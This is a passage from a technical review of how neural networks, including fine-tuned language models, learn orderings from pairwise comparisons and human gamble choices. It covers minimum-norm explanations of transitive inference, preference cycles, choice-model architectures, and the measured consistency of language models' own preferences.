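Here r is a rank for each item, and t is a memorised response that applies to one pair only. The cost of each part depends on the conjunctivity factor, α, which measures how far the network represents a pair as a unit. To calculate α, one compares the internal representations of identical pairs, of pairs that share an item in the same position, and of pairs that share nothing:

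α = 1 − 2 × (similarity when sharing − similarity when distinct) / (similarity when identical − similarity when distinct).

If the three similarities are 1, 0.4 and 0, α is 0.2. At α = 0, the network represents the two items separately and can only subtract ranks, which makes it a score model. At α = 1, it is a lookup table with an entry for each pair. Networks with one hidden layer typically have an α between 0 and 0.3.

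Up to a constant factor, the sum of squared weights is

cost = 2/(1 − α) × (sum of squared ranks) + 1/α × (sum of squared memorised responses).

Suppose a network with α = 0.2 must output 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C. The table compares three ways to do this.

| Method | Ranks of A, B, C | Memorised response per trained pair | Cost | Output for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise both pairs | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
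| Rank the items | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Cheapest mixture | 0.67, 0, −0.67 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 1.33 |

For every α below 1, the solution with the smallest penalty includes some ranking. It never includes a memorised response for A and C, because that would increase the penalty without helping to fit any training label. The ranks alone therefore determine that A wins against C.

In a longer chain, the output is stronger for items further apart in rank, such as A and F, than for closer items, such as A and C. Similarly, people and animals are usually more accurate when the items are further apart, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect.

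These results don't show that the network has learned the rule of transitivity. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) contrasts ordering with a task in which the learner must infer that A and C belong together because A belongs with B and B with C. This relation is also transitive, but subtracting ranks cannot solve the task, and networks with fixed features fail at it. They succeed at ordering because assigning one number to each item happens to be a simple way to fit the comparisons.

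The explanation does not extend to all networks. Lippl and colleagues found that networks whose internal features change a lot during training generalise poorly on orderings. These networks also keep a norm small, but it is the norm of their hidden weights, which produces local responses without transitivity. However, *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* describes other feature-learning networks that generalised perfectly despite having no obvious transitive structure before training, though they arrived at different internal solutions.

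### Transformers trained on neighbours

Language models are transformers, networks that learn their own features. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained very small transformers, with one layer and about 50,000 parameters, on chains of 10, 15 and 20 items. Singh trained them only on neighbouring pairs, in both orders, and tested them on all the other pairs.

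Before training, an item's embedding was unrelated to its rank. At the best point in training, the embeddings lay close to a line. For the chain of 15 items, an item's position along the main axis of the embeddings correlated with its rank at 0.96. The networks were also more confident when two items were farther apart.

The embeddings formed a line only with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Singh explains this with a minimum-norm proof. Suppose a network reads a score from each embedding, and each item's score must differ from its neighbour's by at least 1. Any part of an embedding that does not affect the score increases the norm without helping to separate the items, so the embeddings with the smallest norm lie on a line. They are also equally spaced around zero, which for five items gives scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

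The trained networks spread out the items at the ends, whereas the proof gives equal spacing. Partial memorisation is a more likely explanation than Singh's suggestion that the end items can drift because each appears in only one comparison, since the proof gives equal spacing regardless of how many comparisons an item appears in. Cheng and Lippl's formula for a network with α = 0.2 also gives wider gaps at the ends, with five items ranked at 0.91, 0.36, 0, −0.36 and −0.91.

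The ordering did not last. Accuracy on the training pairs reached its ceiling almost immediately. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, but then both it and the line deteriorated as training continued. Singh reports the results from the point in training when accuracy on distant pairs was highest. A developer who has only asked people about neighbours could not identify that point, because doing so requires the right answers to the distant pairs. Accuracy on the training pairs would not reveal the decline, since the network had already learned those pairs.

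Whether a transformer can infer an ordering also depends on whether it learns the order in its weights or reads it in the prompt. Geerts and colleagues compared the two using chains of seven images. When the order stayed the same throughout training, a two-layer transformer trained only on neighbouring pairs correctly inferred the order of the other pairs. When each prompt instead gave a new order as a list of neighbouring pairs, and the training questions were also about neighbours, the transformer learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label. It performed at chance on difficult questions about other pairs.

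The second transformer learned to infer the order from the prompt if the training questions included distant pairs. It also learned to do this without such questions if Geerts and colleagues first trained it on linear regression problems, which encourage a network to represent things as positions on a line. A reward model learns from choices by updating its weights, while a chatbot given a list of a user's past choices reads them in its prompt. Good inference in one case is therefore not evidence of good inference in the other.

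### An order with one exception

The chains so far had no cycles. Cheng and Lippl add one comparison that contradicts the rest, and call the task transitive inference with exceptions. Of these experiments, it most closely resembles the choices of a person who is mostly orderly but whose choices contain a cycle.

In an example with nine items, A to I, a network learns that each item beats the next, and also that F beats D. Because D beats E and E beats F, these three form a loop. A, B and C are above the loop, and G, H and I are below it. Cheng and Lippl think a good learner should memorise the loop but still infer that A beats C, that G beats I, and that everything above the loop beats everything below it.

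#### The formula

They prove that the network's outputs are

- for a pair it never saw: r(A) − r(B);
- for a trained pair: m × y + (1 − m) × (r(A) − r(B)), with m = α/(α + 1/c).

The label y is 1 if the first item won in training and −1 if it lost. The number c is smaller when regularization is stronger. Regularization is a penalty on large weights, used to keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its data. With no penalty, c is infinite and m is 1, so the network reproduces every training label exactly, including the ones that form the loop.

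The paper gives the ranks as a long expression in hyperbolic functions, which is equivalent to a simpler condition on each item:

μ × rank = (wins − losses) − (sum of its rank differences from the items it met in training), with μ = 2(α + 1/c)/(1 − α).

Under this condition, when μ is close to zero, the rank differences must match the training labels as closely as possible. When μ is large, the ranks become small and follow each item's record of wins and losses. The table gives the solutions for three networks.

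| Network | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, no penalty | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| α = 0.2, no penalty | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.41 | −0.94 |
| α = 0.2, c = 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.45 |

The network in the first row is a score model and cannot reproduce the loop. It gives the looped items equal ranks, as the score network of 2022 nearly did. The network in the second row outputs exactly 1 for D over E, E over F and F over D. It also gets every pair right across the loop, although C beats G by only 0.16.

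#### Why the ranking runs backwards

In the second row, the ranks rise from D to F, although the network learned that D beats E and E beats F. One reason is that F won two of its three comparisons, while D won only one of its three.

Cheng and Lippl explain the backward slope by the size of the weights. If A, B, C and D are lowered by a small amount x from their ranks in the first row, and F, G, H and I are raised by x, neighbours outside the loop stay one rank apart but all the large ranks move closer to zero. The sum of squared ranks falls from 28 to 28 − 24x + 8x². The ranks inside the loop now run the wrong way, so the memorised responses have to make up the difference, and their sum of squares rises from 3 to 3 + 6x². For small x, the first sum falls roughly in proportion to x, while the second rises only in proportion to x². Some backward slope therefore always requires smaller weights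 overall than a flat ranking, if the network can memorise at all.

The distortion spreads to the items outside the loop. D pulls down its neighbour C, and F pulls up G. Without a penalty, the network predicts that G beats C once α exceeds one third. In a chain without an exception, the ranking stays in the right order for every α below 1.

Comparisons between an item outside the loop and one inside it go wrong sooner. In the second row, F already ranks above C, although C beat D, D beat E and E beat F. Cheng and Lippl (2026) do not count this as an error because the loop makes the right answer unclear. *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (Cheng and Lippl, 2025), a shorter paper on the same task, reports that a chain of seven items with a loop from C to E needs an α below 0.3. By the 2026 formula, E overtakes B at roughly that value.

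With one more item at each end of the chain, the network reverses the order of the items just before and just after the loop when α exceeds 0.17, instead of 0.33. Lengthening the loop from three items to five, with three items still on either side, lowers this limit only to 0.31.

#### How regularization causes errors

A penalty on large weights makes things worse here, although it usually helps a network with new examples of the kind it was trained on. The penalty raises μ, which moves the ranks further towards the records of wins and losses, and it lowers m, so the memorised responses correct the ranks less.

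For the nine items, the network ranks G above C whenever 3α + 2/c is greater than 1. With α = 0.2, this happens when c is below 5, as in the last row of the table. The error is systematic, so retraining the network from different random initial weights would produce it again.

Under a stronger penalty, the network also gets training pairs wrong. At c = 0.5, its outputs for D over E and E over F are both about −0.006, while its output for the exception, F over D, is still positive at 0.28. The network gets the exception right and the two ordinary comparisons next to it wrong because the backward ranking also puts F above D.

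If the loop includes every item in the chain, each item wins once and loses once, so all the ranks are zero. The network can then memorise the loop but makes no prediction for any other pair.

The network in the second row of the table reproduces a cycle perfectly, but it answers every pair outside its training data by subtracting ranks, so those answers can never form a cycle among themselves. Their consistency results from minimum-norm training and is not evidence that the chooser was consistent.

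### Fine-tuned language models

Cheng and Lippl tested the theory on four pretrained language models, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 2 and 4 billion. They fine-tuned (further trained) the models on questions such as whether the Boise Noise would win against the Biloxi Shrimp. Some teams were invented, like these, and others were real. In another version, the models judged which of two poker hands was more likely to win. Cheng and Lippl repeated the training for each version with 50 or 100 random chains.

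On chains without an exception, the models generally inferred the winners of pairs they had not been trained on, and they were more accurate when the two sports teams were further apart in the chain. With the loop from D to F, they were still broadly above chance on pairs from the same side of the loop. Their accuracy on pairs from opposite sides varied much more, with some models doing well and others picking the wrong winner more than half the time.

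The details also matched. The models had more trouble with D over E and E over F than with the exception itself. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the last layer and increased the penalty, accuracy on C and G eventually fell below chance, while accuracy on A and C declined but did not fall below chance. Adding items outside the loop did more harm than lengthening the loop.

The theory assumes fixed features, but it may suit fine-tuning, which often changes the weights very little. The theory did not explain every result. In low-rank adaptation, a method that uses fewer computing resources and restricts how the weights can change, a tighter restriction often improved performance on the loop, whereas a stronger penalty would reduce it. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and they answered yes or no without reasoning first.

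### Geometric and algebraic strategies

A model that reasons before answering does not need a stored ranking to compare two items. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, distinguish two strategies. The geometric strategy involves storing items in order and comparing their positions. For example, most people know that windmills are larger than toasters without having compared them, because they have a sense of both sizes. The algebraic strategy involves working out the answer step by step. Someone who has just read that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe can infer this way that Leo is taller than Zoe.

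The geometric strategy becomes more accurate with distance because positions further apart are easier to distinguish, while the algebraic strategy becomes less accurate because a longer chain of statements has more steps where an error can occur.

Russin and colleagues found both patterns in the same learners. Forty people learned an order of seven items from feedback. They were more accurate on distant pairs when they answered from memory, but less accurate on distant pairs when they had to use a list of statements about new items. Their response times rose with distance only in the second case. Of 18 language models, 15 were likewise more accurate on distant pairs in familiar orders, such as countries by population, but less accurate on them in invented orders, such as the heights of named people. When the models could reason in writing, almost all needed more reasoning for distant pairs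 in the invented orders.

The researchers then disrupted each strategy in Qwen3-32B. Erasing the direction in its internal representations that encoded the familiar ranking made the model less accurate at answering from memory, but did not impair its reasoning about statements in the prompt. Disabling 32 attention heads, which looked up the relevant statements, impaired that reasoning but not the model's answers from memory. This is better evidence of separate mechanisms than the distance effects alone, because disrupting one mechanism left the other working.

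The strategy a network learns depends on its training data. Small transformers trained mostly on a few orders stored them, while those trained on many different orders of the same items learned to use the prompt. Some networks trained on data between these extremes did both. In a related test, the researchers trained networks on up to ten orders at once. Accuracy from memory fell more steeply when the orders conflicted over the same items than when each order covered different items. Preference data pooled from many people also contain conflicting orders of the same items.

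Both strategies assume transitivity, so neither is a neutral way to learn about a chooser. A stored ranking cannot contain a cycle. Step-by-step reasoning can follow one, but it then contradicts itself. Given D over E, E over F and F over D, it derives D over F from the first two comparisons, despite the third. Russin and colleagues did not test lists with cycles, so it is unclear what the models would do with them.

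### When the labels are facts

Almost all of these experiments used labels that are true or false, or an order the experimenter had fixed in advance. If Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Zoe, Leo has to be taller than Zoe, so an experimenter can mark the answer for an untrained pair as right or wrong. Poker is a partial exception because "more likely to win" contains loops, but a computer can still calculate which hand in any pair is more likely to win. Cheng and Lippl found that, in sampled sets of hands with the same structure as the nine items, hands above the loop usually beat those below it.

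Tests that use facts also draw on what the model learned before the experiment. Singh found traces of familiar orders in Qwen2.5-1.5B without training it further. Along the best-matching axis, the digits 0 to 9 correlated with their order at about 0.81. The correlation for the months of the year was only 0.41, which Singh attributes to the calendar being a cycle.

A model's prior knowledge of a real ordering can help or interfere when it infers an order from comparisons. Cheng and Lippl's models mostly generalised better from true poker rankings than from reversed ones, though Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters did the opposite. The advantage was not consistent once the chain had an exception. Russin and colleagues gave language models statements that agreed with a real order or reversed it, and asked them to answer from the statements. Accuracy was higher when the statements agreed with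 reality in 81 of 110 combinations of a model and a type of fact. Reasoning improved the answers to reversed statements in 98 of the 110.

The same could happen with preferences. A model that has learned common tastes from its training text may use them to fill in comparisons that a person with unusual tastes never made. That would be harder to notice than an error about poker, because only the person could correct it.

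A consistent ranking may be wrong even when the correct order is known. In *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*, people saw the same few comparisons and built stable rankings that differed from each other and from the true order. Cheng and Lippl also cite an experiment in which animals formed a ranking even though the feedback was completely random.

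For preferences, there may be no true order to recover. Tversky's student whose choices were cyclic usually chose the earlier gamble in all four neighbouring pairs of the five gambles a to e. A network that learned these four preferences and inferred the other pairs from a ranking would rank a first and e last. It would be right about the three pairs that are two places apart and wrong about the three that are further apart. Given the symbolic distance effect, it would be most confident that the student prefers a to e, but the student usually chose e.

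## Networks trained on human choice probabilities

Researchers don't have correct answers against which to check a network trained on people's own choices, so they can only compare its predictions with how often people chose each option. A pair model may predict those rates well and still contain cycles, or it may rank the options consistently even though its design does not require it to.

### Thirteen thousand gambling problems

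Most of this research uses gambles, because a few numbers describe each option completely. For a long time, researchers had too little data to train networks on them. The 2015 Choice Prediction Competition offered only 90 problems. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary network trained on those problems did far worse than BEAST, a psychological model that combines a gamble's expected value with several kinds of mental simulation.

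They therefore collected a much larger data set, choices13k, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. It contains 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 people per problem. In each problem, participants chose repeatedly between two gambles. Their pay included 10% of their winnings from one randomly selected problem.

The usual measure of error is the mean squared difference between predicted and observed choice rates, multiplied by 100. An error of 1 means that predictions are typically off by 10 percentage points. On problems held back from training, linear regression had an error of 4.02, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) 1.41, and the best network 0.91. Part of the remaining error is due to chance, since each observed rate comes from few people.

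The best network took the numbers describing both gambles as a single input, so it was a pair model. Its low error does not show whether its predictions formed an ordering.

### From separate values to unconstrained pairs

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used 9,831 of these problems to compare a series of networks, each with fewer restrictions than the one before.

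The most restricted of the trained networks, neural expected utility, learns a utility u for each payoff and weights it by the payoff's probability. A gamble with a 40% chance of $20 and otherwise nothing has the value 0.4 × u(20) + 0.6 × u(0). Neural prospect theory also learns a function that replaces the probabilities with subjective weights, so that a 40% chance might count as 45%. A more general network can calculate a gamble's value as any function of its payoffs and probabilities. All three are score models because they assign each gamble one value.

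The unconstrained network is a pair model, so it can violate transitivity.

| Model | Share of problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | 81.41% |
| Neural prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories (described below) | 84.15% |

The squared error fell at every step. Letting the network use any function to calculate a gamble's value reduced the error more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory had. Moving to the unconstrained network reduced it the most.

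A further comparison shows that greater flexibility alone does not explain this. When Peterson and colleagues let the utility of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, which still gives a score model, predictions barely improved. They improved markedly when the utility could also depend on the other gamble's payoffs. Information about both gambles' probabilities added little more.

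People's choices therefore seem to depend on how a gamble compares with the alternative, not only on a separate value for each. This is a much weaker claim than saying that choices are intransitive. Suppose gamble A offers a 50% chance of $10, A+ offers a 50% chance of $10.50, and B pays $5 for certain. Nearly everyone will choose A+ over A, but people may split about evenly between B and either of the others. No set of scores, one per gamble, fits these choices, just as none fitted the job offers. A pair model can fit them without predicting a cycle.

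In this example, A+ dominates A, meaning that for any given amount, A+ is at least as likely as A to pay that much or more. Problems with a dominated gamble were among those where the unconstrained network differed most from the simpler theories. The other main group involved choices between likely losses and high uncertainty.

Peterson and colleagues used this finding to build the mixture of theories. It has two utility functions, one of which gives extra weight to losses, and two functions for weighting probabilities. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the weights for blending these functions. If one gamble dominates the other, the model doesn't use the values and predicts the same learned probability for all such pairs. The model was almost as accurate as the unconstrained network and needed less data. Because the blend depends on both gambles, its predicted preferences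 can also form cycles.

Scores may also fit badly because the data pool people who disagree, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture of theories to individual participants, its error on those participants' other choices was 5.8, compared with 6.3 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how common cycles could be. Any ranking gets at least one pair wrong in a cyclic triple, so if the unconstrained network's whole advantage of 2.5 percentage points over neural prospect theory came from cycles, at most about 7% of triples would be cyclic. The figures are also compatible with no cycles.

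### Noise in the online choices

In 2024, other researchers tested whether networks trained on choices13k had learned about people in general or only about that data set. They trained networks on one data set and tested them on another. A network trained on the laboratory choices of the 2015 competition had an error of 0.53 on new laboratory problems but 2.77 on choices13k. Networks trained on choices13k also did much worse on the laboratory choices than on new problems from their own data set. Overfitting probably doesn't explain this, since the networks predicted new problems from their own data set well. The participants in the two data sets seem to have behaved differently.

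The laboratory and online data differed most when one gamble was clearly better. For these dominating gambles, 95% of choice rates lay between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

The researchers then treated the online participants as noisier versions of the laboratory ones. In the model that fitted best, 27.6% of people guessed, and the log-odds of everyone else's choices shrank to 62% of their laboratory size. An option chosen 95% of the time in the laboratory would be chosen 76% of the time online. This adjustment, which has two free parameters, reduced the laboratory network's error on choices13k from 2.69 to 1.49, more than half the way to the error of a network trained on the online choices.

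Noise of this kind moves every rate towards 50% but never across it, so it can't create or remove a majority cycle. But it can make a pair model look better than a score model. Suppose attentive people choose A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. If their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, they choose A over C 99.7% of the time. If 27.6% of participants guess, the observed rates become 83%, 83% and 86%. Scores that fit the first two rates predict 96% for the third. A pair model can learn that no rate goes above about 86%, but a score model cannot, even though all the attentive people share the same values.

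Some of the unconstrained network's advantage may therefore reflect guessing, but how much is unclear. The noise model left a large part of the gap unexplained, and laboratory choices are an imperfect standard because laboratory participants also fail checks of whether they have read the instructions. Peterson and colleagues had repeated their main findings with 1,000 problems and new participants, but they too took part online.

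### Imposing structure or learning it

A developer can build a restriction such as transitivity into a network or let the network learn whatever the data contain. Restrictions help most when data are scarce. Bourgin and colleagues applied a mild restriction by training a network on about 100,000 problems with choices simulated by BEAST before training it on human choices. On the small 2015 data set, this reduced the error from 7.39 to 0.53. With all the training data from choices13k, it made almost no difference (0.945 compared with 0.947).

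BEAST's predictions only gave the network a starting point, which enough real choices could override. A score model stays transitive however much data it is trained on. Other networks fall between these extremes because they must satisfy a weaker condition.

#### Regularity

One such condition is regularity, which requires that adding an option to a menu never raises the share of people who choose any of the others. All random utility models satisfy it because they assume each person picks their favourite, so a new option can only take people away from the existing ones.

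Regularity compares menus of different sizes, whereas transitivity concerns pairs, but the two are connected. When people choose one of A, B and C, the three shares add up to 1. Under regularity, A's share is at most P(A over C), B's is at most P(B over A), and C's is at most P(C over B). These three probabilities must therefore add up to at least 1, which means that the opposite ones add up to at most 2:

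P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The upper limit in the triangle test is the strength of the majority cycle among Condorcet's three voters. A network that satisfies regularity can predict a cycle that strong, but no stronger.

#### Networks that allow violations

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Neural Network Based Choice Model for Assortment Optimization*, built a network that can break this limit. It takes the list of options on offer and outputs a score for each. The scores can change with the menu, so A may score differently against B than against C.

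They tested it on simulated choices based on two well-known experiments. In the first, 57% of customers choose a web subscription, 29% choose print and web together, and the rest buy nothing. When a print-only subscription is added at the same price as print and web together, nobody chooses it, but the other two subscriptions swap shares. The share for print and web rises to 57%, which violates regularity. The network predicted 55% for that share, while two models that satisfy regularity predicted about 43% both before and after the change.

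The other simulation contains a cycle. Gamble A offers a 1 in 4 chance of $6, B a 1 in 3 chance of $4, and C a 1 in 2 chance of $2.

| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated choices | 75% | 75% | 80% | 2.30 |
| Network | 76% | 74% | 80% | 2.30 |
| Markov chain model (a random utility model) | 62% | 62% | 76% | 2.00 |
| Logit model (one score per gamble) | 42% | 43% | 64% | 1.49 |

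The Markov chain model got all three majorities right but could not exceed a sum of 2. The logit model ranked C first and A last, which contradicts two of the three majorities. Only the network reproduced the cycle at full strength. Wang and colleagues put the cycle into the data, so this result shows what the network can represent but is not evidence of how often people choose in cycles.

The extra freedom makes the network's predictions worse when data are limited. In another simulation, customers chose among 50 products according to a logit model. When trained on 1,000 choices, the network had a loss of 3.04, compared with 2.65 for a fitted logit model. With 100,000 choices, the two were almost equal. When the simulated customers instead followed a mixture of rankings, the network was again worse with 1,000 choices (2.71 compared with 2.50) but clearly better with 100,000 (2.23 compared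 with 2.47). On real purchases and travel choices, Wang and colleagues report that the network was about as accurate as the best conventional model in most cases.

#### Networks restricted to random utility

Aouad and Désir (2022), in *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks*, took the opposite approach with RUMnet, a network that can only represent random utility. RUMnet uses several versions of each customer and each product, which differ in features that the data do not record. Five versions of the customer and five of the products, for example, give 25 combinations. For every combination, the same utility network scores the options and turns the scores into choice probabilities. RUMnet then averages these probabilities to make its prediction.

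Aouad and Désir prove that RUMnet can come as close as desired to any random utility model that meets mild conditions. It can therefore represent a mixture of conflicting rankings, including one with a majority cycle, but it can't violate the triangle limit or regularity.

They compared it with other models on two real data sets. Swissmetro contains about 10,000 survey answers about travelling by car, train or a proposed high-speed service. Expedia contains about 400,000 hotel searches with up to 39 options each. The table gives the share of choices each model predicted correctly.

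| Model | Swissmetro | Expedia |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with simple scores | 62.3% | 30.6% |
| One neural score per option | 77.1% | 41.2% |
| RUMnet | 79.3% | 42.5% |
| Unrestricted network | 74.9% | 32.8% |
| Unrestricted random forest | 77.6% | 30.9% |

RUMnet had the highest accuracy on both. On Swissmetro, however, the random forest's predicted probabilities fitted the choices better, with a loss of 0.523 compared with RUMnet's 0.561.

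On the Expedia data, the model with one neural score per option did nearly as well as RUMnet, so most of RUMnet's advantage over the unrestricted network probably came from scoring every hotel with the same network. The unrestricted network received the features of all the hotels as one long input and had to learn how to use each position in the list. Aouad and Désir also suspect that the large number of inputs caused its poor results. The Expedia results therefore don't show that travellers obey random utility, because a restriction can improve predictions by leaving the model less to learn, even if people sometimes violate it.

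#### Neural utility for lotteries

In *Logit neural-network utility*, Hsieh, Ke and colleagues (2025) impose full transitivity by using a score model. They derive the model's form from a set of axioms, which they also use to decide which models to consider. They point out that more flexible models, including those of Peterson and colleagues, may violate transitivity.

The data came from the 2018 Choice Prediction Competition, with 169 problems for training and 45 for testing. Even a classical theory could overfit so few problems. Expected utility with a freely chosen utility for every prize had a test error of 19.47, while a version with two adjustable parameters had an error of 1.98, the same as prospect theory.

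The neural model did better after the researchers built some known features of human behaviour into its first layer. Some units responded to prizes that were almost certain, and others to losses below a reference point. The resulting network's test error averaged 1.74. The improvement is modest for a test of 45 problems, and the error varied by about 0.17 between training runs.

Most of the improvement came from lotteries that mixed gains and losses. The network's error on these was 1.16, compared with 2.24 for expected utility. But Hsieh and colleagues calculated the network's figure from the training run with the lowest test error out of 15, so it is biased in the network's favor.

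We can't tell from these results how much accuracy a network loses when it is required to be transitive. Bourgin and colleagues' pair model had an error of only 0.48 on problems from the same competition, but Hsieh and colleagues left out problems with unknown odds or correlated payoffs and ignored whether participants had already seen the results of earlier choices. A fair comparison would train both kinds of network on the same problems.

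#### Penalties for implausible predictions

A developer can also discourage unwanted predictions without ruling them out. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, did this for predictions of how people travel. Their networks sometimes predicted that more people would drive if driving became more expensive. They added a penalty to the training loss whenever the predicted chance of choosing a form of transport rose with its own cost:

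total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty.

λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a test with 10,000 trips from Chicago, demand fell as cost rose in 88.8% of cases without the penalty and 99.0% with one version of it. Accuracy hardly changed, from 72.9% to 73.0%. A conventional logit model gave plausible results in 99.8% of cases but was less accurate, at 71.8%. With only 1,000 trips, the penalties raised the share of plausible results by about 20 percentage points and slightly improved the predictions.

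A developer could penalise cycles in the same way, by repeatedly picking three options during training and adding to the loss if the predicted majorities form a cycle. The resulting ordering would partly reflect the penalty, so it would be weaker evidence about the people. But if removing the cycles made predictions of new choices worse, the cycles probably reflected something in people's behaviour. If accuracy stayed the same or improved, they were more likely errors of the network.

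### Better predictions and the wrong order

A model may predict choices well and have a consistent ordering, but the ordering may still be wrong. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues could check this in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* because one of their data sets contained both pairwise choices and separately collected rankings. Participants judged which of two voting districts was more compact, and small groups of people ranked six sets of districts.

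They compared five models of the choices. The Bradley–Terry model gives each district a fixed score. A variant counts only the features that vary most among the districts on offer. The linear context logit starts with fixed weights for a district's features and then shifts them according to the average features of the districts on offer. Their own model, CRCS, assumes that people have a stable utility for each option but only a rough impression of it. People therefore also compare the options feature by feature, so their choice can depend on the rival option even though the utilities do not change. The last model combines CRCS with the shifting weights.

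The table shows how well each model predicted new choices and how well its utilities matched the separate rankings. Kendall's τ measures the match and is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Model | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Match with rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3432 | 0.162 |
| Bradley–Terry, most variable features only | 3432 | 0.217 |
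| Linear context logit | 3305 | 0.286 |
| CRCS | 3371 | 0.622 |
| CRCS with shifting weights | 3276 | 0.525 |

The linear context logit predicted choices better than CRCS but recovered the ranking much less accurately. Without ties, a τ of 0.286 means that the model and the people order 64% of pairs the same way, while 0.622 means 81%. The combined model predicted choices best but matched the rankings slightly less well than CRCS alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

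The two columns are not perfectly comparable, because De Peuter and colleagues added penalties on some of the models' parameters before comparing the rankings. They found these penalties essential for recovering a sensible order. The test was also small, with only six sets of districts, and compactness is a judgement about shapes, not a preference. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a model by its predictions alone when the aim is to learn what people value.

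CRCS also offers an explanation of Peterson and colleagues' finding in which people's preferences are stable. People may find it hard to work out what each gamble is worth to them, so they judge it partly by comparing it with the other gamble. Their choices would then depend on which gambles are paired.

### Counting cycles in a network's predictions

Counting the cycles in an unconstrained network's predictions could settle whether it has a consistent ordering, which prediction error cannot do. A researcher would take many sets of three gambles, use the trained network to predict choices for all three pairs in each set, and record how often the predicted majorities form a cycle. The researcher should present each pair in both orders and average the two predictions, so that a bias towards the first position does not look like a cycle. For choices13k, the gambles should have at most two outcomes,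 because one of the two positions in each problem allows no more.

If one gamble in a set of three is much better than the other two, it will beat both, and a cycle is impossible. Finding few cycles among random gambles would therefore be weak evidence of transitivity. The test should include gambles of similar value and gambles like Tversky's, where small differences in the chance of winning add up to a large one.

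If all three predicted rates are close to 50%, tiny errors can produce a cycle, so the researcher should report separately how many cycles have a clear majority for every pair (for example, at least 60%) and how many exceed the triangle limit. The cycles should also appear in networks trained from different random starting weights.

The usual baseline is a model that picks winners at random, which produces a cycle in one of every four triples of options. This is too easy to beat. A better baseline uses simulated people whose preferences have no cycles. The researcher would fit a score model to the real data, use it to simulate choices on the same problems with the same number of people, and train the unconstrained network on those choices. Any cycles in its predictions would come from noise and training. Only a clearly higher number of cycles in the network trained on real choices would suggest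 that the people's choices contained cycles. The simulated people should include the right share of guessers, since guessing also makes scores fit badly.

Even then, the network would mostly be extrapolating, because Bourgin and colleagues drew their problems at random from a very large space, and their data rarely, if ever, contain all three pairs from the same three gambles. The last step is to offer people the sets for which the network predicts a cycle, along with similar sets for which it does not. Each person should answer all three pairs twice in one session, as in Birnbaum's experiments. If the pooled choices form the predicted cycle but individuals rarely repeat one, the network has learned a disagreement between people. If individuals repeat the cycle, the network has found intransitive preferences that a score model would have missed.

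The method needs only predicted choice rates, so it would also work for a language model trained to predict human decisions. The researcher would have to vary the wording of the questions as well, because a cycle that disappears when the same gambles are described differently is more likely to come from the wording than from the people.

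## Whether language models' own choices form an ordering

A language model can make choices as well as predict people's choices. Its prediction of how often people take a safe gamble over a risky one is right or wrong about those people, but its own choice between the gambles does not have to match anyone's preferences. Human preferences still influence its choices, because developers train language models on text by many people and then on annotators' comparisons. But any ordering in those choices belongs to the model and not to a particular person.

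The answers do bear on the narrower question of whether a network trained on human data chooses consistently when its design does not force it to. Language models are pair models, because they read both options in one prompt. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a language model's last step, which scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one, works exactly like a random utility model. If the only answers are "A" and "B", this is the Bradley–Terry formula. But each score belongs to a letter in one particular prompt, and the letter that stands for a portfolio can get a different score when the other portfolio changes, so the formula does not make the choices transitive across prompts.

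### Forced choices among 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and had them answer "A" or "B" to say which they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and combined the answers into a choice probability. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, using a program that favoured outcomes that had appeared in few questions and pairs with similar estimated utilities.

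The researchers then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x's mean is 1 higher and each variance is 0.5, x is chosen 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models, as measured by a standard knowledge test. These models also had fewer cycles, and for the largest models the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. More capable models were also more confident in their choices on average, and the researchers use this confidence as a stand-in for completeness. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or replaced "A" and "B" with other labels.

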